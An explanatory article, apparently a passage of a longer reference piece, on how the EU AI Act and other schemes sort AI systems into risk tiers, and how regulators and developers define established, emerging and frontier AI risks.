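# Tiered risk classification of AI systems and the treatment of emerging and frontier risks

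## What a risk tier is and how it works

In tiered risk classification, a regulator or developer sorts artificial intelligence (AI) into levels of risk and attaches duties to each level. The lowest level usually carries no duties, and the highest carries a ban or a halt to development. The main legal example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, amended in 2026. Several companies that build the most advanced models have also published their own tiers in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs.

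### Risk, harm, tiers and safeguards

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act defines it this way in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and so do most writers on the subject. The Act doesn't define harm separately, but its definition of a "serious incident" gives an idea of the range: a death or serious damage to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

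A line between acceptable and unacceptable risk has to account for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but refuse a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one. This example comes from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened.

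A risk tier is a level of risk, defined in advance, that carries particular duties or safeguards. A threshold is the line between two tiers, stated in some measurable quantity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a three-tier version in which a risk is acceptable as it stands, acceptable once the developer has taken specified measures, or unacceptable under any circumstances. Some tiers have no threshold in this sense, such as the AI Act's levels for AI systems, which are based largely on lists of purposes. Some scholars call the boundaries between those levels risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues object that the boundaries don't specify likelihood or severity.

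A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Caputo and colleagues distinguish security measures, which stop thieves from copying a model, from deployment measures, which stop users from misusing it (for example, training the model to refuse dangerous requests). Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Schemes differ on whether safeguards can change the tier. In Caputo and colleagues' approach, a developer can add safeguards until a system drops into a lower tier. Under the AI Act, the tier mostly determines which safeguards are required. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), putting a human in charge of the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is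 one of the duties that come with the tier. The provider must also reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but the system stays high-risk after that.

### Models and systems

Much of what follows depends on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The AI Act makes a similar distinction in one of its recitals, the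 explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. The recital describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*).

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so two companies can have separate duties for what looks to a user like one product. Courts also have to decide which company is responsible. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case about AlienChat, an application that produced obscene material. The court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model's developers, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

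### The steps every scheme shares

The makers of a tiered scheme choose a quantity, set one or more thresholds on it, and decide what each resulting tier requires. Someone then assigns a model or system to a tier, and the developer does what that tier requires. This could be nothing, a notice to users, further testing, tighter security or a pause.

The duties can be more or less prescriptive. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company may choose any safeguards that reduce the risk enough. In their example, which uses invented figures, a company might learn that a new refusal technique costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model, and compare that with the alternatives. A regulator could instead require specific safeguards in each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues see a case for this stricter approach while the science of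 safeguards is young, and wherever regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

Developers usually classify their own systems, at least initially. Under the AI Act, the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, classifies the system before selling it, and national authorities supervise. For the most advanced models, Caputo and colleagues want developers to repeat the classification, with a forecast before training starts, tests during and after training, and a reassessment after release if the model or the threats around it change. They also recommend a safety buffer so that measurement error does not place a borderline system in too low a tier.

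### Why the lines come first

Regulators sort AI systems in advance partly because they have limited capacity for oversight. Without a list of high-risk uses, an authority would have to examine every system or choose its targets case by case. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications in the group without particular risks, such as spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games. Even within the eight sensitive areas that the AI Act names, such as education and policing, only specific listed uses count as high-risk.

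Developers also need to know their duties early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that some safeguards take a lot of money and time to prepare, and that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions become ad hoc. The forum is an association of AI developers whose members write many of these thresholds, so it has an interest in presenting them as sound. But its point about time seems right, because a company cannot secure its computers against a foreign intelligence service in the week after an alarming test result.

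The third reason to fix the limit beforehand is to keep companies honest. Once a company has paid for a model and wants to release it, it has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance blocks this motivated reasoning. They also admit that it creates a new temptation, because a company that cannot move the limit can still stay under it by producing an artificially low estimate. They propose that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors estimate separate parts of a scenario so that no one person controls the overall estimate. A fixed limit therefore helps only to the extent that somebody other than the developer can check the estimates.

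### Four quantities and the trade-off between them

Existing and proposed schemes mostly measure one of four things. The first is use, meaning the purpose a system serves, which a regulator can largely determine from the provider's documents and marketing. The second is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The third is capability, meaning what a model can do, which developers determine by testing it. The fourth is risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm, which someone has to estimate.

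| Quantity | Example of a line | What follows beyond the line |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The system's purpose is on a legal list that includes recruitment | Legal requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP, in the AI Act | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Capability | The model can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Stronger safeguards before release |
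| Probability of harm | The model raises the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points | More safeguards, or no release |

Koessler and colleagues link three of these in a chain, with compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but people care about risk, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Any scheme that uses the chain has to trade ease of measurement against how directly it tracks risk.

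Compute is a loose proxy for capability, and capability is a loose proxy for risk. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms can put dangerous abilities into smaller models, while some very large models may have only harmless ones. Capability leads to harm only if someone willing and able to misuse the model gets access to it and society's defences fail. Koessler and colleagues think that companies have tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without considering how likely that is, which can make the resulting limits too strict. Estimating the risk directly would avoid both proxies, but there is little data from past incidents, so the estimates rely on modelling and expert judgment.

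They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability should be the main trigger for extra safeguards, and risk estimates should help to decide where to set the capability thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found broadly similar views among 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally favoured several types of threshold with separate purposes and widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. However, the survey included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants volunteered doubts about them.

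Use is a fact about the setting rather than the machine, so it is not part of the chain. A regulator can tell from a listed purpose who might get hurt and how, which is not possible from a FLOP count. However, a carefully built product and a carelessly built one with the same purpose fall into the same tier.

### One hiring tool, measured four ways

Suppose a small software firm pays for access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many systems. The firm writes instructions telling the model to score job applicants, adds a page where employers upload CVs, and sells the result.

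The tool is high-risk when measured by its use, because recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The firm, as provider of the system, has duties that start to apply in December 2027.

The tool barely counts when the measure is training compute, because the firm trained nothing. The FLOP count measures the compute used to train the underlying model, and it would be the same if the model were used to write recipes. If the count exceeds the legal threshold, the model's developer takes on the extra duties.

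A capability test is also a test of the model. Company frameworks focus on abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model could stay below every threshold for those abilities and still mark down good job applicants for taking time off to raise children.

The probability of harm is closest to what an applicant cares about. To measure it, someone would have to estimate how often the tool rejects suitable people for bad reasons, how much each rejection harms them, and how many employers use the same product. The Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so even individual cases of unfair treatment are hard to establish. Caputo and colleagues suggest that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently hard to quantify.

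These results are compatible because classifying by use addresses the risk that the tool treats applicants unfairly, while compute and capability tests address much larger dangers from the model. A regulator who relied on only one measure would miss some of these risks.

### Why general-purpose models strain the scheme

Tiers suit a product whose maker can describe its purpose and behaviour before selling it. The developer of a general-purpose model can do this only in part.

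First, the model's uses are open-ended, and it was the software firm that chose recruitment, not the model's developer. The European Commission's draft guidelines try to address this problem for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots. Under the guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An employer who turns a chatbot that is not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants may also take on a provider's duties. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

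The abilities are also uncertain, since developers discover some of them only after training. Caputo and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds, because someone else may get more out of the model than the testers did. After release, users can connect a model to other software or let it use more computing time on each answer. The model may then belong in a higher tier, even though its parameters have not changed.

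Later modification can change both purpose and ability. If the firm trains the model further on an employer's past hiring decisions, it changes the model's parameters, which counts as changing the model under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. If it lets the tool search the web for information about applicants, it changes only the system. Either change could create new risks, but different companies may have the resulting duties.

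Koessler and colleagues defend limits on risk against the objection that model developers, like electricity companies, should not answer for what customers do with their product. They consider the concern valid but think regulators can specify which effects a developer is responsible for, since tort and criminal law already require more than mere causation. They see the strongest case for holding the developer responsible where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable instead. By that standard, the firm that sells a hiring tool is mainly responsible if it unfairly rejects an applicant, while the model's developer is responsible if the model helps someone build a biological weapon.

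## Tiers based on what an AI system is used for

Under the EU AI Act, most duties for an AI system fall on its provider and depend on what the provider says the system is for. Before launch, the provider works through a series of legal tests based on the purpose stated in its own instructions, marketing and technical documents.

The European Commission draws the AI Act's risk levels as a pyramid with four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. A decision tree is a better picture because one system can have duties from two levels at once. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built such a tree for employees of a large industrial company. The first question is whether the Act applies, since it excludes, for example, military systems and ordinary software that only follows fixed rules. The next questions are whether the system does something the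 Act bans, whether it is part of a regulated product, and whether its purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. A provider whose system is on the list can still look for an exemption. Every provider whose system isn't banned then checks the transparency duties, even if the system is high-risk.

### The nine prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act bans nine practices by the Commission's count:

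- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
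- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or political opinions
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions
- generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

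Many of these bans are narrower than their usual short titles suggest. For instance, police software that predicts crime from a suspect's known links to earlier offences doesn't rely on profiling alone, so it falls outside the ban and is probably high-risk instead. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

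Lawmakers added the ninth ban in 2026, and it has applied since 2 December of that year. According to the amending text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate this material. It also may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse as examples. One image generator can therefore be banned while another with the same purpose and abilities is allowed, because only the second has proper safeguards. Elsewhere in the Act, safeguards usually don't affect a system's risk level. For users, the ban depends on purpose, so it covers someone who uses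 a system in order to make such material but not someone who generates it by accident.

### High risk through a regulated product

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, covering products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

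Much depends on the term "safety component", which the 2026 amendments redefined. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would qualify. Software that predicts where passengers are waiting normally wouldn't, but it would if a fault in it could also make the lift crash into the top of the shaft.

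The amendments also changed the product list. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers cover the remaining requirements through each industry's own rules. The maker of an industrial robot will therefore find most of its AI duties in machinery law, even though the robot's AI may still be formally classified as high-risk.

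### High risk through a listed use

Annex III covers systems that don't have to be part of a regulated product. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list of uses within these areas is exhaustive, but the Commission can formally amend it.

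Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is covered if and only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The system doesn't have to be in use yet, and misuse the provider can foresee isn't part of the intended purpose.

The wording can produce fine distinctions. Scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is a listed use, while scoring companies is not. The guidelines conclude that a system scoring a sole trader's business from business data alone isn't evaluating a natural person, even though a sole trader is legally an individual. They reach a similar conclusion when a company's owner personally backs its loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit, although the owner could lose a house over the loan.

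The guidelines also include a rule meant to stop providers from avoiding the list by splitting a system into parts. If several components work together towards a listed purpose, they count as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. Without this rule, a company could sell one module that extracts facts from CVs and another that compares lists of facts, and claim that neither selects job applicants.

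### The exemptions and why profiling defeats them

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk level even though its purpose is on the list. The idea is that some systems in sensitive areas have too little influence on decisions to pose a significant risk. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
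- it improves the result of something a human has already finished, such as the wording of a report
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents

A human reviewer's role can be evidence that a system's task really is preparatory, although adding a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, as the previous section explained. The provider itself judges whether the task is preparatory, and the draft guidelines provide for registration and monitoring of the systems that benefit from that judgment.

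A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or financial situation.

The profiling rule makes sense given the purpose of the exemptions. Almost any score can be called "preparatory" if a human makes the final decision, but an employer who sees that one applicant scored 91 and another 47 will probably read the first application more generously. Under the rule, regulators don't have to argue about how much influence each score had. The rule also covers some harmless systems, since a tool can profile people while evaluating them only in a trivial way.

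### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 applies to certain kinds of AI system whatever their risk level. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, audio, images and video so that software can detect it. Companies that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it, and those that publish deepfakes must generally disclose that the content is artificial.

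The classification imposes no duties for a system that meets none of these tests, but data protection and consumer law still apply. The Act also requires all providers and users of AI at work to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments softened that requirement, and companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

| Result of the tests | Main consequence | Start date |
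|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | No sale or use in the EU | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High risk, listed use | Risk management, data quality controls, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, regulated product | Largely the same requirements for products in Section A, checked together with the product's other safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
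| Transparency duties | Notices to people and marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| None of these | No duties specific to the level | Not applicable |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set the two dates for high-risk systems, replacing the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers passed it partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, although secondary sources give different adoption dates (European Parliament Research has 29 May 2026). It took effect on 27 July.

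The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the regulation left most of the transparency duties unchanged. The exception is that providers of some content-generating systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Providers of most listed systems will check their own compliance. Harmonised standards are supposed to make that easier, because a system that follows them is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems marketed before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without it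 meeting the new requirements.

### Three cases

A vendor sells a **CV-screening tool** that scores job applicants. This isn't a prohibited practice, though adding a feature that reads candidates' feelings from video interviews would risk breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work. No product-safety law covers the tool, but Annex III does, because its recruitment entry includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

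The scoring tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the decision, because scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling. The vendor therefore can't claim the exemption for preparatory tasks and needs to meet the requirements in the table. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format would have a much better claim to the exemption. The employer has lighter duties, such as following the vendor's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the tool.

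An online shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. This purpose isn't on any list, so the classification ends at the transparency step. Although the chatbot is low-risk, the provider must still make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If a bank used the same chatbot to assess whether individual customers qualify for a loan, the chatbot would become high-risk, even with the same underlying model.

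**A general chatbot that a manager uses to rank applicants.** A manager pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends first on how its provider has presented it. Under the Commission's draft rule, described in the previous section, a system marketed for almost anything is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers openly advertise theirs for human resources work. On that reading, many general chatbots would already be high-risk before a manager used them to rank applicants. The provider would have the main duties, and the employer would have the same lighter duties as in the first case.

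Suppose the provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials. The chatbot isn't high-risk, but the employer may take on all of a provider's duties by changing the chatbot's purpose. A new provider is normally entitled to technical information and access from the original one, but under the amended Article 25 it loses that entitlement if the original provider clearly specified that the system must not become high-risk. The employer would then have to document and test the chatbot without being able to examine its internal workings.

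It is unclear whether one manager using a chatbot for an afternoon has this effect. The manager might instead be misusing the system, which the Act treats separately from a change of purpose. If the employer built the practice into its hiring process, with a standard prompt and instructions to staff, a change of purpose would be much easier to show. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible in such cases.

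### Can people apply the lines?

The classification only works if different people usually classify the same system the same way. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) was an early test by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. With several partner companies, appliedAI classified 106 systems from ordinary company departments. It found 19 high-risk systems (18%) and 44 low-risk ones (42%), and thought one might be prohibited. It could not tell whether the other 42 (40%) were high-risk.

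Nine of ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while in accounting and finance it was unclear whether seven of ten were. Some cases were unclear because the drafts had left open terms such as "critical infrastructure" and "safety component". In others, appliedAI couldn't tell whether a company that is legally required to check for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act and, as appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes, the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3). Some systems were also described in little detail, which increased the share classed as unclear. appliedAI reported that EU institutions expected most of the unclear cases to be low-risk, but appliedAI thought companies would choose the higher level to be safe.

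*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger test by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final Act to 628 German startups. Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI by these startups from public descriptions. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties only, and 48.3% were low-risk. None was developing a prohibited system.

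The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the law had become clearer, because the samples and methods were too different. The researchers couldn't classify software that analyses batteries, because whether it performs a safety function depends on where the customer installs it. They also describe shift-planning software that may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. A provider would know many of these details, so outsiders working from websites probably overstate how uncertain providers would be.

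The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5–15% that the Commission predicted in 2021. I̶t̶

 compares two different things, though. The Commission's prediction was about the share of AI applications, while the institute labelled each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each on average. If only 7% of uses were high-risk and they were scattered at random, about a quarter of startups would still have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the true share of uses is likely to be above 7%, but the result doesn't refute the Commission. The researchers also left out the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the high-risk share further.

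A startup that wrongly classifies its product as high-risk could spend money on compliance it doesn't need, and one that wrongly leaves its product out of that level could face a fine. The institute cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into line with the Act.

Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees apply the decision tree to their own AI projects, then had 67 more use it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about product-safety laws, which requires knowing whether any of about 20 laws both covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Some of the 11 observed employees also made mistakes about the prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. All the participants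 worked for one company, and the study recorded how hard they found the task but not how often they got it right.

Expert agreement is a more direct test, but there is little evidence on it. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two open-source systems from their documentation. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the experts said the documentation alone didn't support applying the rule on biometric categorisation, which had decided the risk level. Two systems are too few to show how often experts disagree, but the disagreement over the segmentation tool is serious because the classification determines whether the tool is banned or allowed with safeguards.

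Across these studies, people fairly consistently agree when the list names a familiar activity, such as recruitment, and disagree when the answer depends on a borrowed legal concept or on a detail of how the customer uses the system. The Commission's draft guidelines should help with the borrowed concepts. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they give examples of systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that would be high-risk if not for an exemption. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines even though they aren't binding. Guidelines can't do much when details about the customer's use are missing, because a provider selling to many kinds of customer may not know them either.

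### Lists of uses are not measurements of risk

The main objection to the Act's levels is that nobody measures the risk of each system. The Act defines risk by likelihood and severity but assigns levels mostly by checking a system's purpose against a list. A hiring tool that a café uses to fill two jobs a year gets the same level as one that screens millions of applicants for large employers, although the second could do far more harm. A system with a new and dangerous purpose also stays below the high-risk level, however likely or severe the harm, until someone adds that purpose to the list.

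Lawmakers considered the likelihood and severity of harm when they chose the Act's high-risk uses, and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider factors such as the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible before adding new ones. The high-risk requirements also include assessing the risks of the individual system, but the Act has no step in which that assessment changes the system's risk level. The exemptions come closest, but they depend on the kind of task the system performs and involve no estimate of harm.

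The usual defence of lists is that they give legal certainty. A provider can find out its duties before it has any data on harm, and a regulator can check them by reading the provider's documents. The classification also has the same effect in every EU country. If levels were based on estimates, providers would again be tempted to produce low ones, and small firms would need expertise that even large AI developers are still working out how to acquire.

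I think this defence is good for the central cases and weaker than it sounds for the rest.

In recruitment, nearly everyone using the list reaches the same classification with little effort. In product safety and biometrics, providers can be unsure which level applies to their system, and that level may also not match the system's risk. Replacing the list with individual risk estimates would probably increase this uncertainty, at least for harms that are hard to quantify, such as unfair rejection. A more modest change would be to keep the list and add a measure that is easy to count, such as the number of people a system affects.

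Other critics think the high-risk level demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This criticism is mostly fair for listed uses, whose requirements stayed largely the same. It is less fair for products, because the amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to its own rules.

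### Schemes outside the EU

Several other governments also start from what a system is used for, but they differ in what else they consider and how much judgment they leave to the person classifying it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a single main category called "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, healthcare, hiring or loan decisions, and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The second condition requires some judgment about severity, which the EU's list avoids. To limit the resulting uncertainty, the law lets a company ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact. Companies with high-impact systems need human oversight and plans for managing risk and protecting users. The law has no equivalent of the EU's prohibited level.

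Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026. It defines three risk levels by the harm a system could do. High-risk systems could cause significant damage to life, health, legal rights, or public and national interests. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low-risk. The medium level covers many of the same systems as the EU's transparency duties, but Vietnam's law includes the reason for the duties, the risk of confusion or manipulation, in the definition. Providers classify their own systems, so broad phrases such as "significant damage" leave them more room for interpretation than a list of uses would.

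Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer to the EU's approach. The version the Senate approved in December 2024, before the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, bans systems that pose "excessive risk" and lists high-risk uses. It also gives regulators criteria for extending the list, including the scale of use, the effect on vulnerable groups and how hard the damage would be to reverse. As in the EU, these criteria help decide which uses belong on the list, and providers don't use them to calculate a score for each system.

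As passed, Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance or healthcare. The test centres on the system's actual influence, whereas the EU looks first at its intended purpose. If a manager ranked applicants with a general chatbot and then followed the ranking, the question would be how much the chatbot influenced the decision, regardless of how it was marketed. Influence is hard to establish from outside, however, particularly if the manager claims to have barely looked at the ranking. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and debate about rewriting it continued into 2026.

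Canada comes closest to basing its tiers on a measurement, though only for its own government's systems. Since 2019, a federal directive has required departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate administrative decisions. It covers matters such as the type of decision, the people affected, the data, how long the effects would last, and how reversible they would be. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four impact levels. The levels range from I, for minor, brief and reversible effects, to IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

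Safeguards can lower a Canadian system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation gets a 15% reduction in its impact score, so a system that started at 52% would drop from Level III to Level II. Unlike the EU's high-risk level, this rewards departments for reducing risk. But the score is a sum of points that officials assigned to answers, not an estimate of how likely any harm is. Departments also answer the questions about their own projects, which gives them some incentive to answer favourably.

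China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, proposes grading AI risks by the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. Grading by scale would separate the café's hiring tool from the one that screens millions of applicants. Grading by intelligence takes account of what the system can do, which purely use-based schemes leave out. The framework is guidance and doesn't itself impose legal duties.

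## Established, emerging and frontier risks

A list of high-risk uses works best for harms that lawmakers already know about. The EU could put recruitment on its list because people had seen unfair hiring long before AI. Regulators and developers also want to deal with harms that have barely begun or that nobody has seen yet. They usually call these "emerging" or "frontier" risks.

An established risk has caused harm often enough that people can describe and estimate that harm from experience. An emerging risk is new, or has recently changed, and the evidence for it is still limited. A frontier risk is severe and comes from abilities that only the most advanced models have, or that developers expect them to gain.

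The three categories use different criteria, so they don't form a single scale. Whether a risk is established depends on how much evidence of harm exists, whether it is emerging depends mostly on how new it is, and whether it is a frontier risk depends on whether it needs the most advanced capabilities. The table gives rough assessments of five risks against these criteria. The evidence entries for fake images, biological weapons and loss of control follow the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

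| Risk | Evidence of harm | Novelty | Need for the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly | Documented, though individual cases are hard to prove | Old problem in a new form | None |
| Someone makes fake intimate images of a real person | Well documented, with little data on how common it is | Recent | Low |
| Criminals use AI in cyberattacks | Growing quickly in 2026 | Old crime at a new speed | Low for simple attacks, high for complex ones |
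| A novice builds a biological weapon with a model's help | Mostly tests and modelling | Old weapon, new route to it | High |
| Humans lose control of an AI system | Laboratory studies and theory | New | High |

Fake intimate images can be classed as emerging because they are new, or as established because there is evidence that they cause harm. A regulator who took "emerging" to mean "unproven" would wait for data on a harm that already has victims. One who took it to mean "frontier" would look for the cause in the most advanced models, although the cause lies in other models.

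### How different bodies draw the lines

No standard three-way definition exists, and writers use the same word for quite different things.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which studies how to govern risks of all kinds, starts its definition of emerging risks with novelty. On its page *emerging risk*, the IRGC includes both new risks and familiar ones that appear in a new context, and says that people may not understand such risks well enough to be confident in any countermeasure. Elsewhere the IRGC describes emerging risks as "unfamiliar to their managers", and IRGC (2018) guidelines contrast them with "familiar" risks. On this view, a risk is no longer emerging once its managers know how to handle it, even if it still causes harm.

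The IRGC's definition also covers old technology. *A characterisation of emerging risks* describes risks that appear when the circumstances around an established product change, for instance because infrastructure ages or managers become overconfident. The existing rules look adequate in such cases but may not be. In AI, a bank might replace the simple statistical model behind its credit scores with a general-purpose model but keep its old checks.

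Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risks" for "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", which is closer to what others call frontier risks. The 2025 edition of their report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves out. They explain this narrower scope by saying that policymakers need the most help where scientific understanding is most limited, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, assess the broader effects.

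A risk can meet their definition even if the evidence for it is strong, though. They say the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities is now robust, while evidence on some other risks still relies on modelling, theory and controlled laboratory studies. The risks they chose also include job losses and loneliness among people who use AI companions, and neither seems to need the very latest model, so the report's contents don't exactly match its definition.

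The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has a stricter filter. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier safety framework:

- Marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already provide.
- Severity and scale: the result could be severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
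- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
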